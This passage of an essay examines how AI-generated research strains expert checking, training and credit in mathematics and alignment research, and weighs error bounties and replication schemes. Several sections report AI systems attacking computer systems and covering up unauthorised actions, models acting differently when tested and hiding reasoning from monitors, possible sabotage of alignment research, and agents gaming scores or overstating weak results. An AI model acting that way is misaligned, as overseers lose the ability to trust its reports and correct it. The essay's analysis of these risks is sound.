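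The geometers' advice also has a drawback. They expect thesis topics to become more open-ended and examiners to demand more independence and creativity. Strong students may enjoy this, but weaker ones would lose the modest, well-defined first problems on which earlier students built their confidence.

### Could the worry be overdone?

**AI can teach.** In an experiment with 274 people, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports that hints written by ChatGPT raised mathematics scores by 17 percent, compared with about 2 percent without help. A tutor that can patiently explain any field could be especially useful to a student whose supervisor is busy. But Bastani and colleagues' improved tutor more than doubled practice grades while mostly just preventing harm to learning, so students can feel they are learning much faster than they are.

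**People can learn to check by practising it.** Radiologists become experts largely by reading scans and finding out later what was wrong with the patient. Mathematics students could likewise practise on the many flawed proofs available, such as the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October. An AI system could also plant thousands of errors in correct proofs, although these may be easier to find than the errors models make by accident. None of the studies here compared this kind of practice with ordinary research training.

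**Fewer experts may be enough.** If Lean checks the steps of most proofs, each one will take experts fewer hours to read. But a shortage of experts would show up late. Suppose a field has 900 experts with 30-year careers, and 30 new ones replace the 30 who retire each year. If only 15 qualify each year instead, the field still has 750 experts after ten years, and few people may notice the decline. If recruitment then returns to 30 a year, the number stays at 750 for another 20 years, until the small cohorts start to retire. Small specialties are more fragile, because a topic with four experts can lose all of them in a decade.

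*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that schools kept teaching arithmetic after they accepted calculators, and proposes that science students similarly reproduce known results by hand. But a calculator does one step of a problem that a person has set up, while an agent can do the whole problem. Robotic surgery may be a closer comparison. According to Yao, it let senior surgeons work with less help from trainees, so the usual ways of learning surgery stopped working, and only some trainees found other ways to learn.

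Chess is a more encouraging case. Computers have beaten the best players for decades, and people still become very good at it. Yao cites a study in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, with most of the gains going to weaker players. But chess tournaments ban computers, so players are rewarded only for what they can do alone, whereas science rewards results however people get them. This suggests that expertise can survive better machines if people are still rewarded for having it.

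### What evidence would settle it?

| Claim | Test | Result that would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relying on AI makes people worse checkers | Each year, give doctoral students papers with known errors, both with and without AI | Heavy users find fewer errors, even when they have AI |
| AI can teach research skills | Randomly give some students an AI tutor that explains but won't solve | They find more errors than students without a tutor |
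| People can learn to check directly | Train one group on flawed papers and another on original problems for the same time | The first group finds at least as many errors in unfamiliar work |
| Fewer experts are enough | Track how long serious errors in published papers go unnoticed | The delay doesn't grow as the number of experts falls |
| AI is driving beginners away | Compare domestic applications in mathematics with those in less exposed fields | Mathematics falls by more |

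Letting the students use AI in some of these tests is important because they will have it when they referee. A student who finds few errors alone could still be a good checker if she catches the ones her AI system misses. Conversely, a student who does well alone could add little to the system's checks if they both miss the same errors.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that researchers could do such work with existing instruments, but also shows how easily it can go wrong. Students in one dataset scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams where they couldn't. Assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so AI may not explain the gap. A fair test would give students the same kind of task with and without AI.

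The first evidence will be application figures, which universities should be able to count within months. Students deciding whether to apply for autumn 2027 are the first to do so after the proofs of 2026. Tests of skill will take much longer, because a student who began a doctorate in 2026 won't referee many papers until the 2030s.

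## What does this mean for alignment research?

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. AI companies want AI systems to do much of this research, so people will increasingly have to judge AI-generated research on whether AI systems are safe. No tool can check most of this work the way Lean checks mathematical proofs, and the field's experts often disagree about what counts as progress.

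### Papers, posts and internal work

Much alignment research appears at the same conferences as other machine learning, where an accepted paper helps with jobs and funding in the usual way. Acceptance is a noisy signal, though. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second run of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

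Researchers also publish on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, where nobody has to approve a post first. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the AI startup Goodfire, posted 26,000 words arguing that neural networks may be much easier to understand than people had thought. One of his examples was a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responds to both cars and cats. That pairing had seemed to make no sense, but he found that the neuron responds to a V shape common to both. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that one researcher called the post a major moment in scientific history, while Chris Potts of Stanford University thought it little more than a hunch. A blog post can evidently earn a lot of recognition before experts agree on whether it is right.

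Some posts make much weaker claims. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading out the concepts represented in a model's intermediate layers. Readers are meant to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. The update lists Kola Ayonrinde, who took part in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, as the project's leader, and credits an earlier forum post for one of the improvements. Credit seems to work well enough here without a journal, partly because anyone can download the code and try it.

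Outsiders can't do that with work that stays inside a company. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reported that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers.

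That assessment covered AI research in general, but a company would have the same reason to hide an alignment method that also made its models more useful. The person who devised the method might be well paid and admired by colleagues, yet have little to show another employer. Nobody outside the company could check the method for mistakes.

### Why the claims are hard to check

Suppose a team reports that a new training method makes a model honest. Honesty has no agreed formal definition, so the team picks a measure, such as the share of false answers to 10,000 questions. A model might give no false answers and still mislead people by leaving things out, so the method could improve the score without making the model honest. The twin prime example had the same problem, but any number theorist could say what that statement should have been.

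Even experts can be unsure what a measure means. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool meant to break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. To see how much an SAE misses, researchers replace some of that activity with the SAE's reconstruction and check the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text. Suppose the loss is normally 1.5, rises to 2.0 with the reconstruction, and would be 11.5 if they blanked out that activity. The SAE has then recovered 9.5 of the 10 points, or 95 percent, which sounds excellent.

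Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that such figures hide serious damage. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model usually made it predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that researchers "just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality", though he guessed that autoencoders could still be useful.

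A model may also behave differently when it is tested. If it can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Researchers have often checked for this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but that is becoming less reliable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

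Finally, some failures are too rare for tests to find. If a model does something seriously harmful in one in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have about a 1 percent chance of showing it, even if they perfectly resemble real use. At 10 million tasks a day, it will happen about ten times a day. An error in a published lemma usually does little harm before somebody finds it, but people may find an error in a safety claim only because a deployed system has done harm.

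### How much of the research can AI do?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The company uses this term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and to use it for alignment research too. It says people still set priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

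AI agents have already done at least one kind of alignment research with a measurable outcome. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which several agents worked in parallel to find better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The setup stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The agents did better than the humans they were compared with, though the comparison was limited.

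Researchers usually score such work by how much of a gap it closes. Suppose the weak model answers 60 percent of questions correctly, and the strong model would reach 80 percent if trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75 percent when trained on the weak model's answers, it has closed three-quarters of the gap. An agent can try hundreds of methods to raise this score. It could also raise the score by finding the correct answers some other way and ignoring the weak model, which would teach researchers nothing about supervision.

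OpenAI published more figures in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and 79 percent of checks on training runs. They failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Since people can usually test whether code works, this failure rate suggests that research doesn't divide neatly into checkable tasks, which AI does well, and the rest.

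Still, other evidence points to such a division. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) measures the task length, in skilled-human time, at which a model fails half the time. That length is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

METR's researchers also tested models on tasks that require judgement. They asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. Both tasks resemble parts of alignment research, which involves designing many evaluations and weighing arguments that no experiment can yet settle. METR's staff presumably reject some evaluations designed by people too, and knowing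 how often would make the models' result easier to interpret. METR also found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. There is good evidence for the chasm. In June, METR (2026) had already found a similar pattern inside AI companies. When progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they did much worse at strategic judgement. It is less certain that the chasm is growing, because nobody has measured performance on both kinds of task on the same scale over time.

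### Six days on two research questions

Kapoor and Narayanan also worked on the most informative experiment so far (Kirgis et al.), which tested AI research in general. The team took the central questions of two papers, one about personas and the other about TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables. Human researchers had submitted both papers to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made them public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers.

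For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing for experiments and full web access. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The people who had spent months on the same question then graded the paper as reviewers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
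| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both papers were clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, and they proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken. But they tested these ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand, and presented negative results from these weak tests as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They spent less than half of their model budget, although the instructions encouraged them to use it all. Both final papers also broke the conference's technical requirements, partly because the agents ignored strict length limits.

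The agents had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to work on. When the team repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, nearly all the same failures appeared, so they weren't specific to one model. But both models are older than the best ones of December 2026, so the results can't show how the newer models would perform.

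### Carlsmith on safe automation

Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* examines what would have to go right. Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of success but that people could easily fail. AI systems could sabotage the research, or people could run out of time. Even without bad intentions, people who can't tell good alignment research from bad may train AI systems to produce work that merely looks good, and then rely on it.

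How serious this is depends on the kind of research. In some projects, researchers are just trying to improve a metric. Others are ordinary experimental science, where researchers have to interpret the results but can run more tests. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate because it consists largely of arguments about situations nobody can safely create, such as one where an AI system could escape human control.

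Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first, because people can judge it reasonably well. Large amounts of automated experimental work might then give them better ways to oversee AI systems, look inside them and predict how training will affect them. With those tools, people would have more reason to trust AI with conceptual questions, even if they couldn't check every argument.

The dispute about human evaluation is older than the essay. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it, as it is in many fields. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, responds to this line of thought. It argues that someone who doesn't understand a problem will struggle to ask an expert for the right thing or to recognise a good answer, whether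 the expert is a human or an AI system.

The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues somewhat supports Leike's side. Human graders had no trouble rejecting the agents' bad papers, and AI reviewers could find faults that the agents couldn't fix. But the agents didn't produce the kind of work Carlsmith warns about, which is harder to reject because it is wrong but good enough to convince an expert.

METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that AI can't yet take over the hardest evaluation. This doesn't rule out Carlsmith's route, which relies on the tools improving along the way. Knowing when they have improved enough is a harder problem. Researchers could test an AI judge on conceptual questions that experts have already settled, but alignment has few of those.

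### The pull of measurable progress

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when people have several tasks and only some are easy to measure, strong rewards for the measurable ones draw effort away from the others. AI agents could strengthen this effect in alignment research, because they speed up measurable work more than work that is hard to measure.

Suppose a researcher can spend a year either raising a benchmark score or trying to work out whether good behaviour in tests will carry over to real use. The benchmark project is worth 1 unit to the field, and other people recognise its value 90 percent of the time, so she expects 0.9 units of credit. The other project is worth 3 units if it succeeds, but it has a 50 percent chance of success and, if it does succeed, a 50 percent chance that anyone can tell. She expects 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 units of credit from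 it, so she chooses the benchmark, although the other project is worth more to the field on average (1.5 units against 1).

If she now has agents that let her finish three benchmark projects a year, she expects 2.7 units of credit, and the other project looks much worse. If everyone else has agents too and the total credit for benchmark work stays the same, each project earns a third as much and she is back to 0.9. So crowding could undo the effect of the agents, but she would still choose the benchmark. She would switch only if others recognised success in the second project more than 60 percent of the time.

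There is no direct evidence yet that alignment researchers are making this choice more often, but the measures companies use show how it might happen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) tracks, among other things, lines of code changed and experiments run. A researcher who spent a month finding out that an experiment wasn't worth running would get no credit for it under either measure. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as measures like these.

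### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed direction

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change that at first looks like an example of this pull. The team had mainly been trying to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts work together. It now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

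Lindsey's reasons mostly concern the need to investigate and monitor models. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so. As models write out less of their reasoning, people also need ways to monitor what goes on inside them. The team found it hard to explain models completely, while translating their internal activity into text was proving more practical. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

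So the team did move from a distant goal towards one where it can show results sooner, but that doesn't mean it simply followed the rewards. Working out why a model misbehaved takes a lot of expert judgement and doesn't produce a neat score. The team is also keeping some basic research on how models think and how training generalises. If a system is already causing incidents, it makes sense to study them first, regardless of which work earns credit.

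Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier and fits the pattern a little better. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how the team gave up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving problems directly and measuring progress with empirical feedback. The argument about autoencoders shows why they might want such feedback, since a field without it can spend years improving a tool that doesn't work very well. The change would do harm if questions without quick feedback, such as whether anyone can fully understand a large model, lost most of their researchers. According to Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the leading models.

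### Who can judge the work?

Nobody seems to have counted the people who can judge alignment research, and the nearest figure is for those who do it. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. If that is roughly right, at least half of them had been in the field for three years or less. Many probably brought useful skills from elsewhere, but few can have seen how a prediction about AI systems turned out over a decade.

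Far fewer people can assess any particular claim. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, because each needed reviewers who were experts on that exact question and could spend days on a review. Both agents finished within a week, and a company could run a thousand of them.

People often enter alignment research through fellowships like the one at Anthropic, where they learn by doing a project with an experienced researcher. These projects have to be small and well defined because they last only a few months. OpenAI's automated intern is also meant for well-defined tasks. If mentors start giving such projects to agents, beginners will need another way to learn to recognize convincing but wrong results. The experiments on deskilling didn't include alignment researchers, so we can only guess how much skill they would lose.

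## Can the work of checking be rewarded?

If checking were better rewarded, beginners would have more reason to learn to judge research, and experts would have more reason to spend time on it. The priority rule gives very little reward for checking. If a postdoc spends three months repeating a well-known experiment and the result holds up, most of the extra credit goes to the original author. If it doesn't hold up, the postdoc can expect a long argument with that author, who may later sit on a hiring committee. A few people have become well known by overturning a famous result, but most checks don't end that way.

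According to ERROR, a University of Bern programme that pays people to find mistakes in published papers, both the checker and the author have "little to gain and much to lose". Journals don't always act on what checkers find. One group told journals in 2019 about serious concerns with 172 clinical trials, and more than five years later the journals had retracted only 22, according to a post shared by ERROR.

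Meanwhile, other people build on the mistakes. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) describes a project whose first two audits found 139 violations of research integrity. Twenty-six clinical guidelines and 94 systematic reviews had cited the flawed trials.

### Bounties for errors

Software companies have long offered bug bounties, payments to outsiders who find security flaws. A programme called ERROR started applying the idea to psychology in February 2024. Its organisers choose influential papers and pay a reviewer a base fee to examine the data, code and citations, plus a bonus that rises with the severity of any errors. Authors must consent, and they are also paid if their paper proves reliable.

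Without the base fee, the scheme would pay checkers only for finding errors and nothing for confirming that a paper is right, which is the problem the scheme was meant to solve.

Russell Poldrack did the first review, of a paper by Jan Wessel, and found errors. The journal's editor saw no need for a correction, according to The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*. Will Lowe later found a major error in a 2018 study that linked police use of lethal force to regional racial bias. ERROR recommended a correction, and the authors took it so well that other researchers called them role models.

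The organisers planned 100 reviews over four years, according to Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors*. Malte Elson, who runs the project, told Gelman (2025) in *The ERROR project* that they had published four by July 2025, one of which reported a major error. The budget is 250,000 Swiss francs until January 2028, or 2,500 francs per planned review. The cost per review will be much higher if they finish only a fraction of the 100.

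Elson concedes that the consent rule excludes many highly cited papers. It probably also makes the sample look better than psychology as a whole, because authors who expect errors to be found in their work can refuse.

In *ERЯOR*, Elson, Hussey and colleagues want to compare the cost of checking with the cost of leaving errors alone, including later grants for work that builds on those errors. A review that stopped a funder from wasting a 500,000-franc grant would save enough to pay for 200 reviews at the planned price. Nobody yet knows how often a review prevents such waste.

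Rege's *The case for a bug bounty in ML* proposes a larger version for machine learning, where code, models and test questions are often public and a checker doesn't need the author's permission. A pilot covering 100 influential papers would pay about $5,000 for showing that test data had leaked into a model's training data and around $50,000 for exposing a fabricated baseline. The total cost would be $3 million to $5 million. That is at least $30,000 per paper, far more than ERROR plans to spend, partly because repeating experiments takes a lot of computing.

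### Repeating studies in bulk

The Institute for Replication brings researchers together to reanalyse published papers, often at one-day events called Replication Games. Participants can earn credit in the usual form by becoming co-authors of a joint paper. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* (2026), published in Nature, reports that 72 percent of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction when the teams varied the analysis. A 2024 working paper from the project covered 110 papers and found coding errors in about a quarter of them.

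Each of these checks is hard to price because participants mostly donate their time. *Replication Games*, a retrospective by someone who took part, notes that repeating a prominent analysis takes a tiny fraction of the time the original study did. The author supports the idea, although the event was a disappointment.

Repeating a study with new data costs more and gives less clear answers. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, involved 865 researchers across its projects, according to LIR Mainz's *Large-scale study on the credibility of scientific findings published* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports one project's attempts to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent across thirteen ways of judging success, with a median of 49.3 percent. A bounty for every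 failed replication would therefore have paid out in 25 to 71 percent of cases, depending on how its rules defined failure.

NIH has tried two approaches. Its Replication Prize rewards ideas for replication and laboratories that make it routine. NIH (2026) announced the winners on 13 May. Fifteen teams and individuals won up to $50,000 each, according to Vanderbilt Health (2026), so the awards cost at most $750,000. One winning team built tools that make brain imaging studies more reliable, and another built a tool that assesses the quality of data in large DNA biobanks. Tools like these could improve thousands of studies, but the prize doesn't pay anyone to check a particular doubtful paper, so there is no count of errors found.

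NIH has also hired a contract research organisation to repeat some of its grantees' studies, with support for the original laboratories to take part. This protects the checkers better than a bounty does, because a contractor's staff don't need the original author's goodwill to get their next job.

Other organisations are trying to make checking count towards a career. FORRT (2026) launched the journal Replication Research in January. In August the Center for Scientific Integrity (2026) gave its first Ctrl-Z Award, for scientists who retract their own work, to a senior researcher and to a junior one who had found errors in a paper as a doctoral student. The center then shared in the 2026 Einstein Foundation awards for research quality, worth €350,000. These efforts are welcome, but a few awards a year won't change what most young scientists expect hiring committees to count.

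### Making authors review

Several big machine learning conferences now require authors who submit papers to review other people's, so the supply of reviews grows with the number of submissions. If every paper needs four reviews and every submission must provide a reviewer who writes four, there will be enough reviews whether the conference gets 600 papers or 60,000.

Organisers pay almost nothing to conscript reviewers, but they have to police them. In 2025 the computer vision conference CVPR rejected 19 papers it would otherwise have accepted because their authors had been grossly irresponsible reviewers. ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026, about 2 percent of submissions, after catching reviewers who had used language models despite agreeing not to. Conferences can punish obvious neglect in this way, but nobody seems to have measured how many errors the conscripted reviewers find.

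Rewarding people for the number of reviews they write can backfire. Haubrock (2026), in *Who should still peer-review, for whom, and with what tools?*, complains that some researchers accept invitations partly because more reviews look good on their public profile, then rely heavily on AI to write them. Haubrock wants editors to treat review as a scarce resource and save human experts for questions that need scientific judgement.

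### When error reports cost almost nothing

Donald Knuth, a computer scientist at Stanford University, has welcomed reports of errors in his books for more than fifty years. According to his *Frequently Asked Questions*, he rewards each error with $2.56, credited to an account at the imaginary Bank of San Serriffe. In *Moratorium* (2026), he announced that he would not look at reports sent after 25 November until he had updated his lists of known errors. Although the reward is not real money, readers with language models were sending reports faster than he could read them, and a random sample suggested that the vast majority were repeats.

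Real bounties have had similar trouble:

- The project behind cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its cash rewards in January 2026 after a flood of AI slop, according to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*.
- GitHub split its programme into public and private schemes in July, as Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes.
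- Around the start of October, Google stopped taking product reports through its open-source bounty. Martin (2026), in *Google stopped paying for tails*, quotes its explanation that most of the automated submissions were "not valid".

Suppose a bounty program pays $1,000 for each confirmed error, an AI-written report costs $1 to produce, and one report in 200 is correct. Each report earns $5 on average, a profit of $4, so the sender gains by sending as many as possible. If an expert earning $100 an hour needs an hour to examine each report, the program spends $20,000 on examination for every real error. A $20 deposit, refunded only for correct reports, would turn the sender's $4 profit into a loss of about $16. A careful checker who is right four times out of five would lose an average of $4 in deposits per report and earn an average of $800 in bounties.

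ERROR avoids the flood by choosing its own reviewers, whereas Rege's bounty board is open and would be much easier to flood. Some of Gelman's readers worried that an author could cheat ERROR by planting an error and splitting the bounty with a friend who reports it. ERROR's organisers replied that authors can't nominate their own papers or reviewers. An author would also have to wait for the paper to become influential, and the bounty is only a few thousand francs.

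AI can also do some of the honest checking. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested AI error-checkers on policy evaluation papers. In July 2026, one model found 99 percent of the errors in papers with a single error each, up from about 30 percent for the best models eighteen months earlier. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year. However, a model with a high detection rate may still raise many false alarms, and real papers may contain stranger errors than those in the test.

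If tools like this work on ordinary papers, paying people per error makes little sense when a machine can find the same mistakes for a few dollars. Authors could run the check before publishing, as Hahnel (2026) recommends in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* The money would do more good as a fixed fee for the person who works out which reported errors are real and whether they matter.

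### Who has the skill to check?

That person needs expertise, and most of these schemes use up experts' time without training new experts. In the Institute for Replication's study, more experienced teams found lower robustness. They may have chosen weaker papers, but the result fits the idea that beginners miss problems.

Rege is more optimistic, arguing that a careful non-specialist with a strong AI assistant can now verify things that used to require an expert. This is plausible for mechanical questions, such as whether a result survives a different random seed. But Rege's plan still needs three senior researchers to judge each claimed error. If each judge spent one day on each claim, a thousand claims would take nearly 14 working years in total.

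Funders could help train beginners by paying them to replicate studies. If AI has made a doctoral student's first original result worth little credit, a paid replication could replace it, though the student would still need an experienced supervisor.

### Credit for explaining and formalising

About a month after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, Karagila (2026), in *Blog posts from 2026*, wrote that most of the mathematicians he had talked to were in no rush to read them. Some were debating whether to decipher the files at all. Their reluctance is understandable, since explaining a machine's proof earns little reward.

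Mathematicians have prizes for this sort of work. The American Mathematical Society awards a Steele Prize for exposition, and the Clay Mathematics Institute has an award for disseminating mathematical knowledge, which first went to Étienne Ghys in 2015. But these prizes usually go to people who already have secure jobs.

In late 2026, Proofs and Prompts ran a series on publishing and credit in which several writers wanted to change what counts as a contribution. Morris (2026), in *Let's stop writing papers…*, argues that mathematicians should produce a wider range of work than journal papers. Goldman (2026), in *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?*, argues that we do not. Gubinelli (2026), in *A living scientific record*, proposes keeping each result connected to its reviews, comparisons and "distillations", with journals as one of several ways to select the best work. Anyone looking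 up the Riemann proof would then also see who had explained it.

A better record helps a young mathematician only if employers read it. AI can also write explanations, so a department that wants to reward understanding would still need the talks and oral examinations that Etingof and Gerovitch recommend.

Formalisation is already recognised as scholarship. It has its own journal, the Annals of Formalized Mathematics, where Loeffler and Stoll published their work on the zeta function. But in November 2026 Axiom followed its Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups with Lean versions of other results, including the Weil conjectures and Faltings' theorem. Translating a known proof into Lean by hand may soon earn little respect. Checking that the definitions are right should earn more, and Axiom's definitions for the classification would be good ones to check first.

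### Should companies pay?

An AI company that releases hundreds of results gets the publicity, while other people do most of the checking. If an expert costs $150,000 a year and needs two weeks per manuscript, reading all 722 manuscripts would cost about $4.2 million. That is less than a third of the $15 million that OpenAI estimates for a run like the Navier–Stokes one.

Producers already pay for some kinds of checking. OpenAI offers up to $172,000 for finding an exceptional security flaw (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Arslan, one of ERROR's leaders, offers €10 of his own money for finding a coding error that changes a number in one of his papers' supplements (*Bug Bounty Program*). AGMAI has asked companies to contribute to the cost of understanding their results. A stricter approach could require a company to deposit a fixed sum per result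 with an independent body, which would spend it on checking whether or not the result held up.

The checker's independence is essential. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. A mathematician who hopes for more checking work from OpenAI has a similar reason to judge its results favorably.

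A charge might also discourage companies from publishing. Two weeks of an expert's time costs about $5,800, which is roughly the cost of making progress on a typical problem with OpenAI's model. The charge would hardly deter a company from publishing a famous proof, but the company might keep hundreds of minor ones to itself, which would be a loss if somebody needed one of them. It might be better to charge less and let the independent body spend the money only on results that other researchers want to use.

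It's also unclear whom to charge. A university mathematician with an AI subscription can produce the same kind of proof as a company, and a fee per result would be hardest on doctoral students. Charging only those who release more than, say, 50 results a year would spare these students, but a company could avoid the fee by releasing results through its users.

The hardest objection is that money can't quickly produce more experts. Paying experts to check results mostly takes their time away from teaching and other research, and in a small specialty there may be nobody to hire. Some of the money would have to fund training, which would take years to produce new experts. The charge would also be as hard to enforce as AGMAI's advice. Journals and prize committees could demand a deposit, but only from companies that want a publication or a prize.

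Even so, there is a good case for making a wealthy company pay for checking when it releases hundreds of results at once, because it created that work.

### Which schemes suit AI safety claims?

The case is stronger for safety claims, because a company profits if people believe that its model is safe and others may suffer if they are wrong. But the schemes work only for claims that somebody can settle:

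| Claim | Scheme that could apply | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A published training method improves a safety score | An open bounty like Rege's, if the code and model are public | The score may be correct and still not measure safety |
| A safeguard blocks a certain kind of misuse | A bounty for each way around it | An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence if failures are rare |
| An unreleased model passed its developer's tests | A contractor that repeats the tests, as NIH has arranged for biomedical studies | The developer controls access and may redact the findings |
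| Good behaviour in tests will carry over to real use | Fixed fees for expert critiques | Experts have no agreed way to decide who is right |

A bounty works best for testing safeguards because one counterexample refutes the claim that a safeguard works, and a judge can usually confirm it by rerunning the prompt. For unreleased models, the contractor would need a guaranteed right to publish in the contract, so that the developer couldn't redact the results as Anthropic did with METR's assessment.

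Rege worries most that authors will retaliate against checkers in ways a bounty programme can't prevent. Alignment research is particularly exposed because it is a small field and a few companies offer many of its best-paid jobs. A young researcher who embarrasses one of these companies for a $15,000 bounty may be giving up a much larger salary. Anonymous reporting would help, but checkers then couldn't list the work on their CVs.
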